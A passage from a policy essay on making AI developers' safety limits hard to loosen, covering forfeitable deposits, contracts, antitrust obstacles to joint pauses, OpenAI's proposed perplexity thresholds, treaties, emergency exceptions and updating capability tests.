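A developer could deposit money that it would forfeit if it loosened a limit. An independent trustee would hold the deposit, and an arbitrator would decide whether a change counted as loosening. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed $450 million to make the change unprofitable if there were no other rule, or $50 million with the 90-day wait.

The money has to go to someone the company doesn't want to fund. If it went to a research institute the company supports anyway, the payment would in effect be a donation. The arbitrator shouldn't receive it either, because the arbitrator would then profit from ruling against the company.

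Contracts can also give customers, investors or insurers a claim against a developer that loosens its framework. A large customer could negotiate the right to a refund, and lenders could charge more interest. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed an emissions target. It missed its target for 2023 and had to pay the higher rate. On $10 billion of debt, such a rise costs $25 million a year, which would hardly affect a decision worth $500 million.

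Insurers probably have the best reason to object when a developer drops a safeguard, because they would pay for some of the harm. They could cancel the developer's cover if it did so without their agreement. But insurers can limit their losses by excluding catastrophes from the policy, which leaves them little reason to care about the worst outcomes.

The main weakness of contracts is that the people who hold these rights can waive them. The developer would ask for a waiver just when customers expected better service from a new model and investors expected higher returns. A claim is harder to buy off if thousands of customers hold it and each can enforce it alone, though a developer would probably resist signing such a contract.

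### Agreements among developers

Competitors have a strong reason to object when a developer loosens a limit. If the leading developers promised one another to keep the same limits and change them only together, none could use a rival's weaker safeguards as an excuse to loosen its own. But such a promise might be illegal in the United States.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", including agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause on developing and releasing models has the form of an agreement to restrict output. The features that would make the pause hold, such as firm commitments, notification, verification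 and consequences for defecting, would also prove that the companies had agreed to it.

Developers might not be able to use safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and mostly fall on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages, whatever the result.

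The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but nothing obliges them to do so. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend legally than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

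The wording of an agreement also matters. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second promise much more favourably, but that promise wouldn't stop any company from loosening a limit.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that they had violated antitrust laws. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the subscribers claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the essay and the endorsements rival executives gave it the same day, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims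 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Public endorsements of an essay seem like fairly weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed, binding agreement would give plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

Amodei had asked in the essay for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that the companies want protection from competition. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has said the company needs no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and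 Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. But those talks appear to be about cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow down.

Officials could give developers more certainty without an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has offered to meet any developer with concerns, and the department can review a planned collaboration in advance. He has pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this precedent doesn't necessarily cover coordination on release dates or the pace of development, and that official guidance can't stop private lawsuits. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect companies that share information about threats,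 but not companies that agree on limits.

Felstead argues that a statute imposing the same limit on every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Developers also couldn't loosen the limit themselves, even if they all wanted to. An antitrust exemption would leave that decision to them, so companies that had tightened their limits together could later agree to loosen them.

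### Pachocki's shared thresholds

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to not crossing common limits on AI development until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

An amendment rule that lets developers loosen a limit only after they make progress on safety is promising, because they would agree to that condition in advance. A rival's launch would not be enough to loosen the limit.

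Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's leaders also proposed this measure eight days later. Pachocki published some of OpenAI's internal scores, where lower means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the logarithm of the perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

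If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%. Scores of 0.76 and 0.69 correspond to 47% and 50%. A limit meant to stop developers just before the next jump would therefore have to separate models with very similar scores.

The scores come from OpenAI's private code, so other developers can't reproduce them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that developers also train on different data and split text into different fragments. Changing the test data could easily move a model's score by more than its distance from the limit, so a developer that chose its own data could in effect change the limit without amending it. An independent body would have to keep a secret set of new text and score every model on it.

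Pachocki acknowledges several of these weaknesses. He notes, in a list reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Microsoft's AI chief has also objected that scores from different companies are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki's proposal would therefore have to rely heavily on its "other measurements".

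Like the later essay from OpenAI's leaders, his proposal leaves open what the first limit would be and when it would start (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*), and who would verify that developers had reached a milestone (International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). If each developer judged its own progress, it could declare a modest improvement in monitoring good enough and move on to the next limit. Without a law behind it, the proposal would also be an agreement among competitors to limit development, which carries antitrust risk.

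### Treaties with verification

An American statute wouldn't bind developers in other countries. Felstead quotes Anthropic's conditions for a pause that would bind them. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

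A treaty could meet these conditions and make a limit very hard to change, because no company or government could amend the limit alone. An international inspectorate would have to administer the treaty. Inspectors could start with large data centres, which are easier to find and measure than a model's abilities. A government might still hide a data centre or spread a training run across many small sites, and better algorithms would let it train a dangerous model with less computing power than the treaty assumed. A government could also withdraw from the treaty. A long notice period would give other countries time to respond, but only if inspections continued during it.

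In his September essay, Amodei treats coordination with non-democratic governments as the last and hardest of three steps. Developers and legislatures will probably have to rely on domestic rules for years before a treaty with those governments exists.

### The case against rigid limits

All these devices make good changes harder as well as bad ones. Developers set their early thresholds knowing very little about what later models would do. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) compares such commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds problems. He argues that polished commitments could take decades, so critics should pay more attention to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve open questions. Companies might promise much less in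 a first draft if they couldn't easily correct it.

Rules written by legislators can become outdated too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a model's abilities depend increasingly on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, so a threshold based on training may soon cover the wrong systems. They doubt that letting a regulator update the threshold would fully solve this, and suggest regulating large developers instead of particular models.

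Saturated tests also need replacing. A developer should be able to replace them cheaply, because it may gain little from the change. If a better test would save a company $5 million but the approval procedure costs $10 million, the company will keep the saturated test.

A rigid limit can even discourage a safer design. Suppose a limit requires a filter that blocks answers about dangerous pathogens. A developer might find that it can remove the relevant knowledge from the model, which would also protect against misuse if someone stole the weights. If the limit mentions only filters, the developer has to keep running a filter it may no longer need, or wait for permission to drop it. Some developers would decide the safer design wasn't worth the trouble.

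### Emergency exceptions

A developer sometimes has to lift even a good limit quickly. During a large cyberattack, for example, the people defending a hospital network might need a model that the developer has promised to withhold. But exceptions tend to grow, as Anthropic's did between 2023 and 2024.

The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise an unapproved medicine in an emergency, but only after the health secretary has declared that circumstances justify it. An exception to an AI red line could work similarly. A body outside the developer would declare the emergency, only named users would get access, and the permission would end after 30 days unless that body renewed it.

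The exception shouldn't cover open weights, which would remain available after the emergency ended. A competitor's launch shouldn't count as an emergency either, because launches happen so often that the limit would soon rarely apply.

### Fixing the purpose and updating the tests

Developers can avoid much of the conflict between firmness and flexibility by separating a limit's purpose from how they measure it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans any toxic chemical that a country holds for use as a weapon, and a separate annex lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor. Changing the ban requires an amendment that no member votes against, but members can update the annex through a simpler procedure. In 2019, after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, members added that family of chemicals, which the ban already covered, to the annex.

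In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests something similar for AI. He pairs each "tripwire", a capability that calls for strong safeguards, with a "limit eval", the hardest test of that capability that anyone could realistically run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task of the same difficulty. That test is impractical to run often, so developers would design tests around it that are easier to run. They could replace these tests at any time, as long as a model that failed the new test would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

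Ayobami proposes a related safeguard against narrow readings. Each risk level would have a general description and a list of example tasks. A model would reach the level if it could do any of those tasks or anything equally complex or dangerous. Regulators could add examples without redefining the level.

For release decisions, the purpose might be to ensure that no novice can make a known biological weapon with the model's help. Changing this purpose would require public notice and outside consent. The developer could update its tests on its own, but an easier test would loosen the limit as much as new wording would. To prevent this, the developer would have to run the old and new tests on the same models and give the results to an outside evaluator. If a model failed the old test but passed the new one, the change would count as loosening and need consent. The outside body would use both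 sets of results to decide whether the old test had been raising false alarms.
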